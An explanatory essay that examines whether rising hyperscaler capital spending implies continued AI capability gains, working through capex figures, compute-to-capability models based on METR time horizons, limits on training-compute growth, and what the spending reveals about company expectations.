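# Does continued AI investment mean AI will keep improving, and what would happen to spending if progress stalled?

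## What is being spent on AI, and what is the argument from spending?

Companies that develop and run AI need many specialised chips, and the servers, buildings and power equipment to keep them working. Spending on such long-lived assets is called capital expenditure, or capex, as distinct from operating expenses like wages and electricity. Five American companies do most of the AI spending: Amazon, Microsoft, Alphabet (Google's parent), Meta and Oracle. They run very large data centres and are known as hyperscalers. Their combined capex rose from $155 billion in 2022 to $381 billion in 2025, and it will roughly double again in 2026.

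Forecasters often treat this spending as a sign that AI will keep improving. Some add that it would drop suddenly if companies recognised that progress had stalled. Both claims depend on who is spending, what they are buying, and where the money comes from.

### Who pays whom

AI labs such as OpenAI and Anthropic develop frontier models (the most capable models at a given date). They sell access to these models and rent much of the computing power behind them from the hyperscalers under long contracts. Anthropic has committed to pay Microsoft at least $44.9 billion between November 2026 and May 2033, whether or not it uses the capacity, according to *Microsoft’s cloud growth accelerates, and so too does the spending* (Herrera, 2026). *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition* (Wachter and Wachter, 2026) lists commitments to Amazon from OpenAI for two gigawatts and from Anthropic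 for five gigawatts of capacity running on Trainium, Amazon's own AI chip. Unlike the other hyperscalers, Meta builds mostly for itself, to run its recommendation systems, advertising tools and in-house models, according to The Next Web's *Alphabet and Amazon outpace Meta in AI*.

The hyperscalers pass much of the money on to hardware makers. About 75% of Microsoft's capex in the third quarter of 2026 went on short-lived assets such as processors, up from 50% a year earlier, according to *微软，业绩全面超预期* (2026), a report on the results by the Chinese financial newswire 财联社. The recipients include Nvidia, which makes the best-known AI processors, and memory makers. Techzine's *Quarterly results* attributes a record 72% margin at Samsung to a shortage of AI memory. Alphabet is both a hyperscaler and a hardware supplier, since it designs its own AI chips, called TPUs, and now sells complete TPU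 systems to other companies.

Neoclouds are newer companies, such as CoreWeave, Crusoe, IREN and Lambda, that build AI data centres, often with borrowed money, and rent out the computing power. Hyperscalers are among their customers. When a hyperscaler is short of capacity and rents a neocloud's chips, the rent counts as an operating expense for the hyperscaler, while the capex appears in the neocloud's accounts.

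Lenders and shareholders also fund AI spending. Hyperscalers long paid for data centres with cash from their other businesses, but most no longer can. Free cash flow is the cash a business generates minus its capex. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) puts the combined figure for Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta at $62 billion over the twelve months to September 2026, down 70% from a year earlier. Alphabet's capex in the third quarter equalled 121% of its operating cash flow. The company covered the gap by selling $28.7 billion of notes and $12.4 billion of new shares, according to *Alphabet's free cash flow drops to negative $9.1bn despite $26.2bn profit* (Rijo, 2026). Those sales came on top of an $84.8 billion share issue announced in June, according to *Alphabet’s Google Cloud revenue doubles to $31 billion* (Gerut, 2026). For two large projects in Louisiana and Texas, Meta will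 instead put up 20% of the expected $41 billion cost and lease the finished buildings, starting in 2028 and 2029.

Some cloud companies also invest in the AI labs that buy their services. Amazon owns a stake in Anthropic, one of its large customers, and booked a $9.5 billion pre-tax gain on it in the third quarter of 2025, according to 陆's (2026) report for the Chinese business outlet Yicai, *盘后股价下跌超7%，亚马逊高额资本支出“吓坏”华尔街*. Microsoft has a similar investment in OpenAI.

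### The figures

Wachter and Wachter assembled the most careful public series in June 2026 from annual reports and earnings statements. The amounts are in billions of dollars.

| Year | Amazon | Alphabet | Microsoft | Meta | Oracle | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 64 | 31 | 24 | 31 | 5 | 155 |
| 2023 | 53 | 32 | 28 | 28 | 9 | 150 |
| 2024 | 83 | 53 | 44 | 39 | 7 | 226 |
| 2025 | 132 | 91 | 65 | 72 | 21 | 381 |
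| 2026 (forecast) | 200 | 180 | 175 | 135 | 65 | 755 |
| 2027 (estimate) | 285 | 255 | 250 | 195 | 105 | 1,090 |

Spending was flat until 2023, then grew by 51% in 2024 and 69% in 2025. The 2026 forecast implies a further 98% increase. The 2026 total would equal about 2.4% of US gross domestic product, compared with a peak of roughly 1.5% for telecommunications investment in the late 1990s. The comparison is approximate because the companies report worldwide spending.

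The 2026 row is more reliable than the 2027 row. Four of the five companies published forecasts for 2026, and Wachter and Wachter took Microsoft's figure from analysts who had pieced it together from its disclosures and investor calls. No company had given a number for 2027, so those estimates start from contracts and plans already on record. The estimate for Microsoft is based on the value of leases it has signed but not yet begun, which rose from $92.7 billion in June 2025 to $196.6 billion in March 2026. The estimate for Oracle is based on its revenue forecast and a $50 billion financing programme.

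The companies have raised their spending plans since June. The next table shows third-quarter capex and successive guidance for full-year 2026, again in billions of dollars. The figures come from Fitzgerald, except Microsoft's quarterly figure, which comes from Herrera.

| | Capex, Q3 2026 | Guidance in January | Guidance in July | Guidance in October |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 78.7 | 200 | 220 | 220 |
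| Alphabet | 51.4 | 175–185 | 195–205 | 195–205 |
| Microsoft | 45.2 | 140+ (estimate) | 175 | 170 |
| Meta | 34.9 | 115–135 | 130–145 | 135–145 |
| Four companies | 210 | 640+ | 720–745 | 720–740 |

Spending in the quarter was a record, 84% above the same quarter of 2025. The four companies had spent over $515 billion by the end of September, so their guidance implies about $205–225 billion for the last three months of the year. Microsoft cut its forecast by $5 billion in October and blamed late deliveries of capacity by other companies. Its finance chief, Amy Hood, said that demand still exceeded supply. If Oracle spends the $65 billion that Wachter and Wachter tentatively estimated, the five-company total for 2026 would be $785–805 billion, about 4–7% above Wachter and Wachter's June figure.

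So far, the companies have described their 2027 spending only in general terms. Amazon expects to spend "meaningfully more". Alphabet's finance chief, Anat Ashkenazi, told investors that capex would "increase significantly" and promised details with the next results (Huamani, 2026, *Google misses Wall Street expectations, Alphabet stock sinks in early after-hours trading*). Gerut gives a 2027 figure of $300 billion for Alphabet but does not attribute it to the company. Fitzgerald thinks the four companies will probably spend a combined $1 trillion that year.

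### Why the totals disagree

Published totals for hyperscaler capex in the same year differ, mostly because they cover different companies. Fitzgerald counts four. The Next Web counts five, including Apple but not Oracle, and puts their total at more than $650 billion for 2026. The research firm TrendForce counts nine, adding ByteDance, Tencent, Alibaba and Baidu to the American five, and forecasts $957 billion for 2026 and more than $1.5 trillion for 2027, according to Telecompaper's *Hyperscaler capex to exceed USD1.5 tln in 2027*. None of these totals includes the neoclouds or xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, which builds its own data centres. Wachter and Wachter put the capex of xAI and the four neoclouds named above at about $17 billion in 2024 and $38 billion in 2025.

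Leases cause smaller differences. Under a finance lease, a company takes on most of the costs and benefits of owning an asset, and accountants record it much like a purchase. 陆 reported that Amazon's finance chief put third-quarter capex at $75.9 billion, while Fitzgerald adds finance leases and gets $78.7 billion. Meta's $34.9 billion includes the principal it repays on such leases, according to Xinhua's *Meta's Q3 revenue rises 26 pct, operating profit falls 37 pct* (2026). Microsoft also counts finance leases, and its cash payments can grow at a different pace from its capex because it often receives equipment in one quarter and pays for it in another.

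For 2022 to 2025, Wachter and Wachter's table uses Microsoft's and Oracle's financial years, which end in June and May, without converting them to calendar years. Microsoft's $65 billion for "2025" therefore covers July 2024 to June 2025. The 2026 figure below it comes from a different kind of source, so part of the apparent near-tripling may reflect how the figures were compiled rather than growth in spending. Forecasts also change quickly. Techzine at one point reported $190 billion for Microsoft in 2026, $20 billion more than the company now expects.

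Capex includes some spending that has little to do with AI. D'Innocenzio (2026) reported in *Amazon offers cautious view after disappointing 3Q results* that Amazon's $220 billion includes robots and satellites. Its cloud division accounted for $51.1 billion of the $78.7 billion the company spent in the third quarter, or about two-thirds. Capex also leaves out commitments to spend later. Alphabet ended September with $924 billion of future purchase commitments and another $152 billion in leases not yet begun and other obligations. Those commitments cover energy and inventory as well as equipment, so they are not all future capex, but they are far larger than a year's spending.

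### What a plateau would be

A capability plateau is a period in which successive frontier models bring little useful gain even though companies use more computing power on them. In a slowdown, which is milder, models keep improving but at a lower rate. The difference can be illustrated with the time horizon, which is the length of task (measured by how long it takes a skilled person) that an AI agent completes at a stated success rate. If the time horizon had been doubling every six months and began to double every twelve, that would be a slowdown. If it stayed about the same over two or three new generations of models, each using more computing power than the last, that would be a plateau.

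The condition about computing power matters because if companies stopped building larger systems, models would be expected to stop improving, and that would be little evidence of what more computing power could have achieved. A flat line on a test where models already score close to 100% is also no evidence of a plateau, because the test can't measure further gains. A fall in price doesn't count as a gain in capability either. Meta expects to make its Muse models more than ten times as cost-efficient within a year, and it could do that without making them any more capable.

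As of December 2026, frontier AI models still appear to be improving. The strongest public models, including Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. Frontier models scored under 1% on the ARC Prize Foundation's reasoning test ARC-AGI-3 when it launched in March, but by November Claude Fable 5.2 scored 79% (Zvi Mowshowitz, *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*, 2026). The evaluation group METR estimated in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025.

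### The arguments from spending

People who point to the spending as a reason to expect progress may have either of two arguments in mind, and often run them together. In the first, the money is a cause:

1. Capex buys computing power, or compute.
2. More compute produces more capable AI models.
3. Companies will go on spending heavily.
4. Therefore AI models will go on becoming more capable.

AI companies use compute mainly to build models (training compute), test research ideas (experimental compute) and run finished models for users (inference compute). Capex pays for all three, and the second premise holds only if enough of the new capacity goes to the uses that make models better. There is also a lead time between deciding to build capacity and using it, which for Meta's leased data centres runs to 2028 and 2029.

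In the second argument the money is evidence:

1. The companies that do the spending are well informed about where AI is heading, since they see research results and unreleased models that outsiders do not.
2. If they saw a plateau, under way or approaching, they would cut their capex.
3. They have not cut it.
4. Therefore they do not see a plateau.
5. Since they are well placed to see one, there probably isn't one, at least not soon.

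Economists call this reasoning revealed preference, which means inferring what someone believes or wants from what they pay for. Wachter and Wachter apply a formal version of it to the figures above to work out how large a jump in productivity would justify the investment. Step 4 of the argument follows from the two premises before it. Step 5 also needs the first premise, because it moves from what companies believe to what is true. A "cut" here means a deliberate reduction in planned spending, so a late delivery of the kind Microsoft reported doesn't count.

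Either argument can hold without the other. On the causal argument, a company that bought chips for foolish reasons would still have the chips, and its models would still benefit. The evidential argument can hold even if the chips improve nothing, as long as the decision to buy them reflects good information about progress.

The companion claim concerns what would happen if the news were bad:

1. Companies spend at the present level because they expect much more capable models.
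2. Recognition of a plateau would remove that expectation, for most companies and their investors at about the same time.
3. Therefore spending would fall suddenly.

The evidential argument holds only if companies would cut spending once they saw a plateau, but the cut could be any size. The companion claim is that the cut would be deep and would come within a few quarters of companies recognising the plateau.

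## Does more spending produce more capable AI?

The argument that more spending produces more capable AI assumes that money buys compute and that compute improves AI. Both are generally true, but it is hard to say how much a given rise in spending will improve AI. Capital spending and training compute can grow at very different rates, and the clearest published model linking compute to capability relies on assumptions that recent data cast some doubt on.

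### From capex to compute

Some capex replaces obsolete equipment. The rest buys additional equipment, and how much compute that adds depends on the prices of chips, memory and power. Companies then divide their compute among inference, experiments and training.

Replacing old chips takes a large share of AI spending because the chips lose value quickly. Hyperscalers spread the cost of servers over five or six years in their accounts, but *When Will AI Be Both Powerful and Profitable?*, an April 2026 investment analysis from Advisor Perspectives, puts the servers' useful economic life closer to three. It reports that the hourly rent for an Nvidia H100, the standard AI chip of 2023 and 2024, fell from a peak near $8 in 2024 to below $3 in late 2025 and below $1 in early 2026. On these estimates, by a chip's fourth year its rent no longer covers its full cost, including the return investors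 require. Three years may be too short, though, because rents can overshoot in both directions and such a steep fall is hard to reconcile with Microsoft's report that demand still exceeds supply.

Net investment, which is capex minus the loss in value of existing equipment, depends heavily on how long the equipment is assumed to last. When Advisor Perspectives made its estimates, four hyperscalers were expected to spend $650 billion in 2026. It estimated that about $215 billion of that would be a net addition if equipment lasted three years, but only $125 billion, or roughly a fifth, if it lasted two.

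The value of the four companies' equipment can grow about as fast as their spending, even if only $125 billion of the $650 billion they spend in 2026 adds to it. So the $125 billion figure doesn't imply that compute grows only a fifth as fast as spending. The figure is about what you get by writing off half of each year's purchases that year and half the next. If the companies spent about $400 billion in 2025, they would write off $525 billion in 2026 (half of 400 plus half of 650). But by the same method, their equipment was worth only about $200 billion at the end of 2025, so adding $125 billion raises its value by more than 60%. Gross capex also grew by more than 60%.

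Net investment also measures the value of equipment, not the processing power that models need. Owners keep an old chip running as long as its rent covers its running costs, and its replacement is usually better. Advisor Perspectives gives the example of a 50-megawatt data centre that can't get more electricity but doubles its compute by installing chips that do twice as much work per watt. Most of that spending would count as replacement in accounting terms.

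Counting the equipment still in service shows how much replacement slows the growth of compute. Suppose equipment works at full capacity in the year of purchase and the year after, then retires. On Wachter and Wachter's figures for five hyperscalers, the equipment in service in 2025 cost $607 billion, and the equipment in service in 2026 will have cost $1,136 billion. That is an 87% rise, compared with 98% for capex. In 2027, on their estimates, capex growth drops to 44%, but the equipment in service still grows by 62%. Replacement therefore slows compute growth only slightly while spending is rising this fast. It matters far more once spending levels off, because within two years purchases would only replace what retires, and compute could grow only through better chips.

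### Prices and the division of compute

Compute per dollar has improved by about 40% a year over the long run. An H100 system cost about $45,000 per chip in 2024, including each chip's share of the building and network. Nvidia's next generation, Blackwell, cost about $55,000 per chip but did two and a half times as much computation, so the cost of a given amount of compute roughly halved in two years.

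Shortages can interrupt this trend. Because of the memory shortage behind Samsung's record 72% margin, buyers pay far more than memory costs to make, and some of the growth in 2026 capex has gone to higher prices. Electricity matters more as a limit on how much compute companies can run than as an expense. New data centres in many regions wait five to seven years for a grid connection, according to Advisor Perspectives, so some companies can add compute only by replacing chips early.

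AI companies rarely publish how they divide their compute. For one calculation, *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) assumes that training takes a tenth of research and development compute and experiments take the rest, based on the research group Epoch AI's analysis of OpenAI's 2024 spending. Inference uses additional compute, so training's share of the total would be smaller still. The share can also change quickly, since much of the same hardware can do all three jobs. If users' demand grows faster than a company's capacity, the company has to turn users away or take compute from research.

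The next table combines these steps for 2026. It uses the same 98% rise in capex and two-year equipment life, and for simplicity counts all capex as spending on compute. The price paths and the fall in training's share are invented for illustration.

| Compute per dollar | Growth in total compute | Growth in training compute if its share falls from 10% to 7% |
|---|---|---|
| Improves 40% a year | 165% | 86% |
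| Stays constant | 87% | 31% |
| Falls 20% in 2026 | 62% | 14% |

When capex doubles, training compute might grow by about 14%, or by 165% if prices follow their usual trend and training keeps its share. We can't tell which from the capex total alone. Hyperscaler capex even fell slightly in 2023, while the systems used to train the largest models grew several-fold, presumably because companies were buying AI chips instead of ordinary servers.

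### A model linking compute to capability

Whitfill and colleagues measure capability by the time horizon, which METR estimates by giving an AI agent more than a hundred tasks, mostly in software, and comparing its successes with the time human experts need for each task. METR then fits a curve showing how the agent's chance of success falls as the tasks take experts longer. The 50% time horizon is the expert completion time at which the curve crosses 50%. It measures task difficulty, and an AI agent usually finishes the tasks several times faster than a person would.

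The model has four quantities:

- Y is the time horizon.
- C is training compute.
- E is experimental compute.
- A is algorithmic efficiency, meaning how much further a unit of training compute goes thanks to better methods.

Effective compute is A × C. If researchers find a method that gets the same result with half the compute, A doubles, and so does effective compute.

The first equation makes the time horizon depend on effective compute alone:

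Y = F(A × C)

The second is a standard economic model of how research produces ideas. It gives the speed at which algorithms improve (the symbol ∝ means "is proportional to"):

dA/dt ∝ A^(1−β) × E^λ, with λ and β above zero

More experimental compute makes algorithms improve faster, and λ sets how much faster. The other parameter, β, represents the tendency of ideas to get harder to find. The equation has no term for researchers because the model assumes that experimental compute is what limits research.

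To get from these equations to a forecast, write g(X) for the proportional growth rate of any quantity X. The growth rate of a product is the sum of the growth rates of its parts, so the first equation gives:

g(Y) = γ × [g(A) + g(C)]

Here γ is the percentage gain in time horizon from a 1% gain in effective compute. Next, dividing the second equation by A shows that g(A) is proportional to E^λ / A^β. Algorithmic progress can be steady only if the top and bottom of that fraction grow at the same rate, which requires:

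g(A) = (λ/β) × g(E)

If experimental compute starts growing faster than this, algorithms improve faster for a while, until the growing difficulty of finding ideas catches up. Whitfill and colleagues calculate that, at recent growth rates, half of this adjustment takes only months.

Finally, suppose that training and experimental compute both grow at the same rate g as total R&D compute. Substituting gives the main result:

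g(Y) = γ × (1 + λ/β) × g

From 2019 to 2025, both the time horizon and R&D compute grew at roughly constant rates. If λ/β is also constant, γ must have been constant too. That makes F a power law, meaning that each tenfold increase in effective compute multiplies the time horizon by the same factor. If F stays a power law, the time horizon's growth rate is proportional to the growth rate of compute.

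Whitfill and colleagues estimate γ at about 0.454 and use a value of about 0.95 for λ/β, taken from earlier work on OpenAI. With those values, increasing training compute tenfold without changing the algorithms would multiply the time horizon by about 2.8. If experimental compute also increased tenfold, algorithms would eventually improve about ninefold, and the two increases in compute together would multiply the time horizon by about 7.7.

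Suppose the time horizon doubles every 7 months while R&D compute doubles every 6. If compute growth halves, compute doubles every 12 months and the time horizon every 14. After 28 months, a time horizon that started at one hour would reach 4 hours, instead of the 16 hours it would have reached on the old trend. Compute would still more than quadruple over that period, so progress can slow markedly even when the supply of compute is large and growing.

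If compute stopped growing, progress would slow gradually. Researchers could run the same number of experiments each year and would keep finding improvements, but each would add proportionally less. Under the model's assumptions, the growth rate of the time horizon would approach zero.

### The test on Llama and Qwen

If the first equation is a power law, time horizon plotted against training compute on logarithmic axes should form a straight line for any fixed set of algorithms, and the lines for different sets should have the same slope. Whitfill and colleagues tested this on two families of openly available models, Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5. Each family contains models of several sizes that its developer trained with nearly the same methods. The researchers estimated most of the time horizons from scores on other benchmarks. They measured the Llama models on METR's own tasks,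 though less carefully than METR usually does.

They then fitted one slope to all 30 data points, with a separate starting level for each combination of model family and benchmark. This shared slope explained 90.6% of the remaining variation (R² = 0.906). The largest models did somewhat worse than a straight line predicts.

Part of that curve may come from how Meta trained Llama. Meta used the same text for models with 8 billion, 70 billion and 405 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model), whereas developers usually give larger models more text. The largest Llama model therefore used its compute less efficiently. When the researchers replaced each model's actual compute with the least compute that could have produced the same training result, the R² rose to 0.949.

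This is decent evidence for a power law across about four orders of magnitude of compute, but it comes from only two families. It also tests only the first equation. Because it holds algorithms fixed, it can't show how they improve, so the claim that experimental compute drives algorithmic progress rests on theory and on the parallel growth of compute and time horizons. The same analysis implies that algorithmic efficiency grew about 3.5-fold a year, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 2-fold to 37-fold.

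### The forecast and the latest time horizons

Whitfill and colleagues based a forecast on OpenAI's projection of its compute spending to 2030, which the technology news site The Information reported in September 2025. They assumed that compute per dollar would keep improving at its past rate and that compute would grow after 2030 at the same rate as in 2029–30. In this forecast, OpenAI's compute grows at about its past rate until around 2028, and then its growth slows.

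With the slowdown, an AI agent that completes one-month tasks half the time would arrive in 2033, instead of 2029 as a simple extrapolation of the old trend suggests. At 80% reliability, the delay would be seven years. Harder milestones would be delayed longer because more of the progress toward them would come after the slowdown begins.

METR's later measurements suggest that AI will manage one-month tasks well before both dates. *Time Horizon 1.1* (METR, 2026), a January update with more long tasks, put the doubling time at 196.5 days for the whole period but 130.8 days, or a little over four months, for models released since 2023. In March, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reported a 50% time horizon of about 12 hours for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. A month of work is about 167 hours, so one-month tasks were fewer than four doublings away. AI would reach them around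 the middle of 2027 at the faster rate, and in 2028 even at one doubling every seven months.

That calculation starts from a very uncertain number. The 95% confidence interval for Opus 4.6's time horizon ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, because METR had few tasks long enough to challenge the model and often had to guess how long those tasks would take people. By May 2026, METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* carried a warning that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

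The growth rate of METR's time horizons is better established than their level. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, redid the analysis to allow for failed human attempts and uncertainty in human completion times. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version. The horizons could be off by a factor of 2.3 in either direction if the human times were systematically wrong. The doubling time could also be wrong if METR gave the harder tasks to more skilled people, a possible bias that the analysis did not test.

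In November METR extended the measurements with much longer and more open-ended tasks. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, describe the capabilities relevant to AI research as improving fast and getting harder to measure. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), some abilities are still growing exponentially, but models are weaker where success depends on judgement. When METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff found none of them useful.

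### Why did progress speed up?

A faster trend is still consistent with the proportional relationship if compute also grew faster. For the doubling time to fall from seven months to 131 days, R&D compute would need to have grown about 60% faster. The growth of the largest training systems has not sped up in this way. OpenAI trained GPT-4 in 2022 on about 24,000 Nvidia A100 chips. The largest systems of 2024 had about 100,000 H100s and about 14 times as much computing power. The data centre that the neocloud Crusoe has been building for OpenAI in Abilene, Texas, was planned to hold 400,000 to 500,000 Blackwell chips in 2026, which would be a further increase of about 11 times. Experimental compute may have grown faster, but there is little public information about it.

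A likelier explanation is that from late 2024 companies put much more of their compute into reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and its successes shape further training. The forum post *METR Time Horizons* estimates that compute for reinforcement learning has recently grown tenfold a year. It predicts slower growth from 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning uses a sizeable share of compute spending. A company can raise that share from 1% to 30% only once, and after that its compute for reinforcement learning can grow only as fast as its total compute.

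The pattern of gains fits this explanation. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found acceleration on three measures, all concentrated in programming and mathematics, where a computer can check answers and reinforcement learning is easiest to apply. METR's main task suite also consists mostly of tasks with automatic checks, so its recent trend may overstate progress on other kinds of work. Some of the speed-up may be temporary, but the predicted slowdown had not shown up clearly by November.

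Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, makes a stronger criticism. Using OpenAI's and Google's data on their own staff's use of AI, he finds that extrapolations of METR's chart overstate the 80% time horizon by a factor of 33 at OpenAI and 41 at Google. The gap itself isn't surprising, since METR warns that its tasks are much cleaner than ordinary work and expects time horizons to differ between kinds of work by several orders of magnitude. It is more troubling that OpenAI's internal time horizon rose much more slowly between June and October than the extrapolations predict. But four months is a short period, and researchers probably give their agents harder tasks as the agents improve, which would hide some of the gain. Naam's data are a good reason not to translate benchmark time horizons directly into useful work, but they are weaker evidence about whether compute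 still improves models.

### How far the assumptions hold

The forecast depends most on the assumption that returns to compute are constant. The downward curve in the Llama and Qwen data could mean that they diminish. When Whitfill and colleagues allowed for diminishing returns, the fit improved slightly, to an R² of 0.972, and the projected delays from a compute slowdown grew. The delay for one-week tasks was seven years, compared with two in the main forecast.

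The unit of measurement also affects whether returns look constant. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed data on 228 tasks and 26 AI models and found that tasks taking people from 2 to 30 minutes were almost equally hard for AI. Raising a model's time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold gains. Models released in 2023 and 2024 mostly had time horizons in the easy range, so part of the apparent acceleration in those years may be an artefact of the scale. Above 30 minutes, difficulty rose fairly regularly with task length, so the scale doesn't explain the rapid gains since 2024.

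A shortage of text could reduce future returns. The largest training run possible on a 2028 system might need about 1,400 trillion tokens (words or parts of words) if developers kept to the most efficient balance of text and model size. Common Crawl, a large public archive of web pages, held an estimated 240 trillion before filtering. Developers can repeat text, generate it or use the compute for reinforcement learning instead, but the past trend is no guarantee that these will work as well as new text did.

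Whitfill and colleagues' main model assumes that compute alone limits research, but relaxing that assumption changes the result only slightly. In another version, human researchers account for about two-thirds of the inputs to research, an estimate taken from earlier work on OpenAI. OpenAI's staff had been growing by a factor of about 1.6 a year. If that continued while compute growth halved, growth in the time horizon would fall by about 45%, compared with 50% in the main version, and a 7-month doubling time would become nearly 13 months rather than 14. The difference is small because staff numbers had grown much more slowly than compute, and because training compute also raises capability directly. The result could change a great deal if AI systems did much of the research themselves, which the main model assumes they do not.

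The model also treats training and experimental compute as one total. Whitfill and colleagues show that this is accurate if the two grow at the same rate, or if their shares match their contributions to progress. Their own figures don't meet the second condition. They put training at one-tenth of R&D compute, which leaves 90% for experiments, while the condition requires experiments to have just under half. Treating the two as one total is therefore accurate only if they grow at the same rate. If experimental compute quadrupled each year while training compute tripled, the time horizon would grow about 9% more slowly than the simplified formula predicts. That error is modest, but forecasts based on capex also face much larger uncertainty about how much compute goes to R&D.

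### Why training compute may slow after 2028

Training systems have grown quickly, largely because companies have spent more on each one. The largest systems of 2024 cost about $4–5 billion, including buildings and power equipment, and the one planned for Abilene in 2026 would cost about $22–28 billion. If costs kept growing at that rate of about 2.35 times a year, a leading system would cost roughly $140 billion in 2028 and $770 billion in 2030.

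Even the 2028 system, at $140 billion, looked barely affordable in 2025, when no hyperscaler spent that much in a year. It looks less extreme now that Amazon, Alphabet and Microsoft each plan to spend more than that in 2026. The 2030 system would cost about as much as all five hyperscalers are spending on everything this year. If costs kept growing at the same rate, a 2032 system would cost over $4 trillion, about 13% of current US gross domestic product. Higher budgets can postpone the limit by a year or two, but they can't remove it without an enormous increase in AI revenue.

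The computing power of the largest training systems grew about 3.5-fold a year from 2022 to 2026. Once spending on each system stops growing, computing power can grow only as fast as chips get cheaper, about 1.4-fold a year. If the 2028 system is built, training systems will have grown about 2,000-fold in six years. At the slower rate, the next 2,000-fold increase would take until about 2050. In the model of Whitfill and colleagues, if growth in R&D compute slowed by the same proportion, a 7-month doubling time would stretch to about 26 months, and the recent 131-day doubling time to about 16 months.

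Construction times could slow growth even if companies had the money. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* estimates that Meta's Hyperion cluster, which will draw more than 1.5 gigawatts, has a lead time of four to five years and will be completed in late 2029 or 2030. Builders can finish a large site in phases, so the Abilene site was to reach 1.2 gigawatts about two years after construction began. Major upgrades to chip factories also take about two years. As projects get bigger, each further tenfold increase in compute tends to take longer.

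Several things could soften the slowdown. Chip makers' profit margins could shrink, but even a 60% cut in the cost of a whole system would equal less than three years of ordinary price improvement and could happen only once. Companies could also train each model for longer, or keep raising their budgets slowly as AI revenue grows. If chip production rose 30% a year and each chip improved by 20% a year, total compute would grow about 1.56 times a year, and the second 2,000-fold increase would come around 2045. But sales of AI chips now pay for much of the research that makes chips better, so if spending on them levelled off, even the 1.4-fold annual improvement might not last.

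## What does spending reveal about what companies expect?

Spending could be good evidence about progress even if each dollar buys less progress than it used to. The strength of that evidence depends on what the people who approve the spending know about future AI models, and on whether they would have spent less if they had seen progress level off.

### Private information and money at risk

The labs' most useful inside knowledge comes from unreleased models and from series of smaller training runs, which show how performance changes with compute. If the gains from compute were shrinking, a lab's own researchers would probably notice first. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), published by RAND in April, reviews methods for forecasting AI that can do most economically valuable work at least as well as people. It notes that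 the labs keep private the most informative data on how much AI is contributing to AI research.

Sounding optimistic also helps companies raise money and recruit, whatever they believe. Their spending on data centres is more convincing evidence of what they expect, because a company that buys too many loses a lot of money. Sarma and colleagues compare today's spending with the AI boom of the 1980s, when the most ambitious project, a knowledge base called Cyc, received about $500 million over a decade. Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta together are spending that much about every six hours this year.

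The argument is stronger for Alphabet and Meta, which both develop frontier models and pay for data centres, than for Oracle, which doesn't develop frontier models and so learns about progress mainly from its customers' orders. Contracts still reflect some of what the labs know, because a lab that expected a plateau would hesitate to sign a commitment like Anthropic's $44.9 billion deal with Microsoft. In many of Oracle's large AI contracts, the customer even pays for the chips in advance or supplies them itself. But a lab that would fail in a plateau anyway has less to lose by overcommitting.

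Inside knowledge may also be less useful for forecasting than the argument requires. Sarma and colleagues observe that people in the same organisation, with similar training and the same data, often disagree widely about how soon AGI will arrive. They also cite an analysis of 95 past predictions about AI timelines in which experts' forecasts looked no different from non-experts'. Forecasting AGI is much harder than judging whether the next model will beat the last one, so insiders probably have a real advantage in predicting the next model or two and a much smaller one in predicting the next five years.

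Much of a company's spending in a quarter was decided earlier, so new commitments are a better guide to its current views. Wachter and Wachter report that Alphabet had $332 billion of purchase commitments at the end of March 2026. By the end of September it had $924 billion. The two totals may not cover exactly the same things, but a company that expected demand for AI computing to level off soon probably wouldn't add commitments on that scale.

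A company can also raise its budget for reasons unrelated to confidence. When Meta raised its 2026 capital spending forecast in April, it cited higher component prices and, to a lesser extent, the cost of capacity for later years.

### From investment to expected productivity

Wachter and Wachter try to quantify the expectations behind the spending. They assume a company keeps adding equipment until the last dollar's worth earns just enough to cover its cost. If the company suddenly wants far more equipment, and the cost of owning it hasn't changed, it must believe the equipment has become more productive.

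In their model, the AI sector's output is:

Y = z^(1−α) × K^α

K is the sector's capital stock, meaning the value of its chips, buildings and other equipment. Productivity is z, and α, which they set at one-third, determines how much output rises with capital. An extra dollar of capital adds α × (z/K)^(1−α) to yearly output. Companies invest until this equals r + δ, where r is the return investors require and δ is the share of its value that capital loses each year:

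α × (z/K)^(1−α) = r + δ

If r, δ and α stay the same, z/K must too, so the capital that companies want is proportional to productivity. This method doesn't require an estimate of r, as long as r doesn't change.

The calculation has four steps:

1. Wachter and Wachter assume that in 2022 the five hyperscalers spent just enough to replace equipment as it lost value. They spent $155 billion, and the model has equipment losing 25% of its value a year, so the capital stock was 155/0.25 = $620 billion.
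2. Productivity then rises by an unknown factor x. Companies now want a capital stock of 620x.
3. In the first year companies replace what has worn out and buy all the extra capital. In each of the next three years they replace a quarter of the new, larger stock. Over the four years they spend 620 × (0.25 + x − 1 + 0.75x).
4. Actual and expected capex for 2024–2027 comes to $2,452 billion. Setting the two totals equal gives x = (2,452/620 + 0.75)/1.75 ≈ 2.7.

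So the companies are spending as if their AI capital had become about 2.7 times as productive. In the model, they would spend about $1,200 billion in the first year and a little over $400 billion in each later year, but their actual spending is rising every year. Equipment bought later has had less time to lose value, so the actual pattern leaves the companies with more capital. If we add each year's capex to the stock and subtract 25% a year for depreciation, the stock reaches about $2,160 billion by the end of 2027, or 3.5 times its starting level. Wachter and Wachter acknowledge that the actual timing would raise their estimate.

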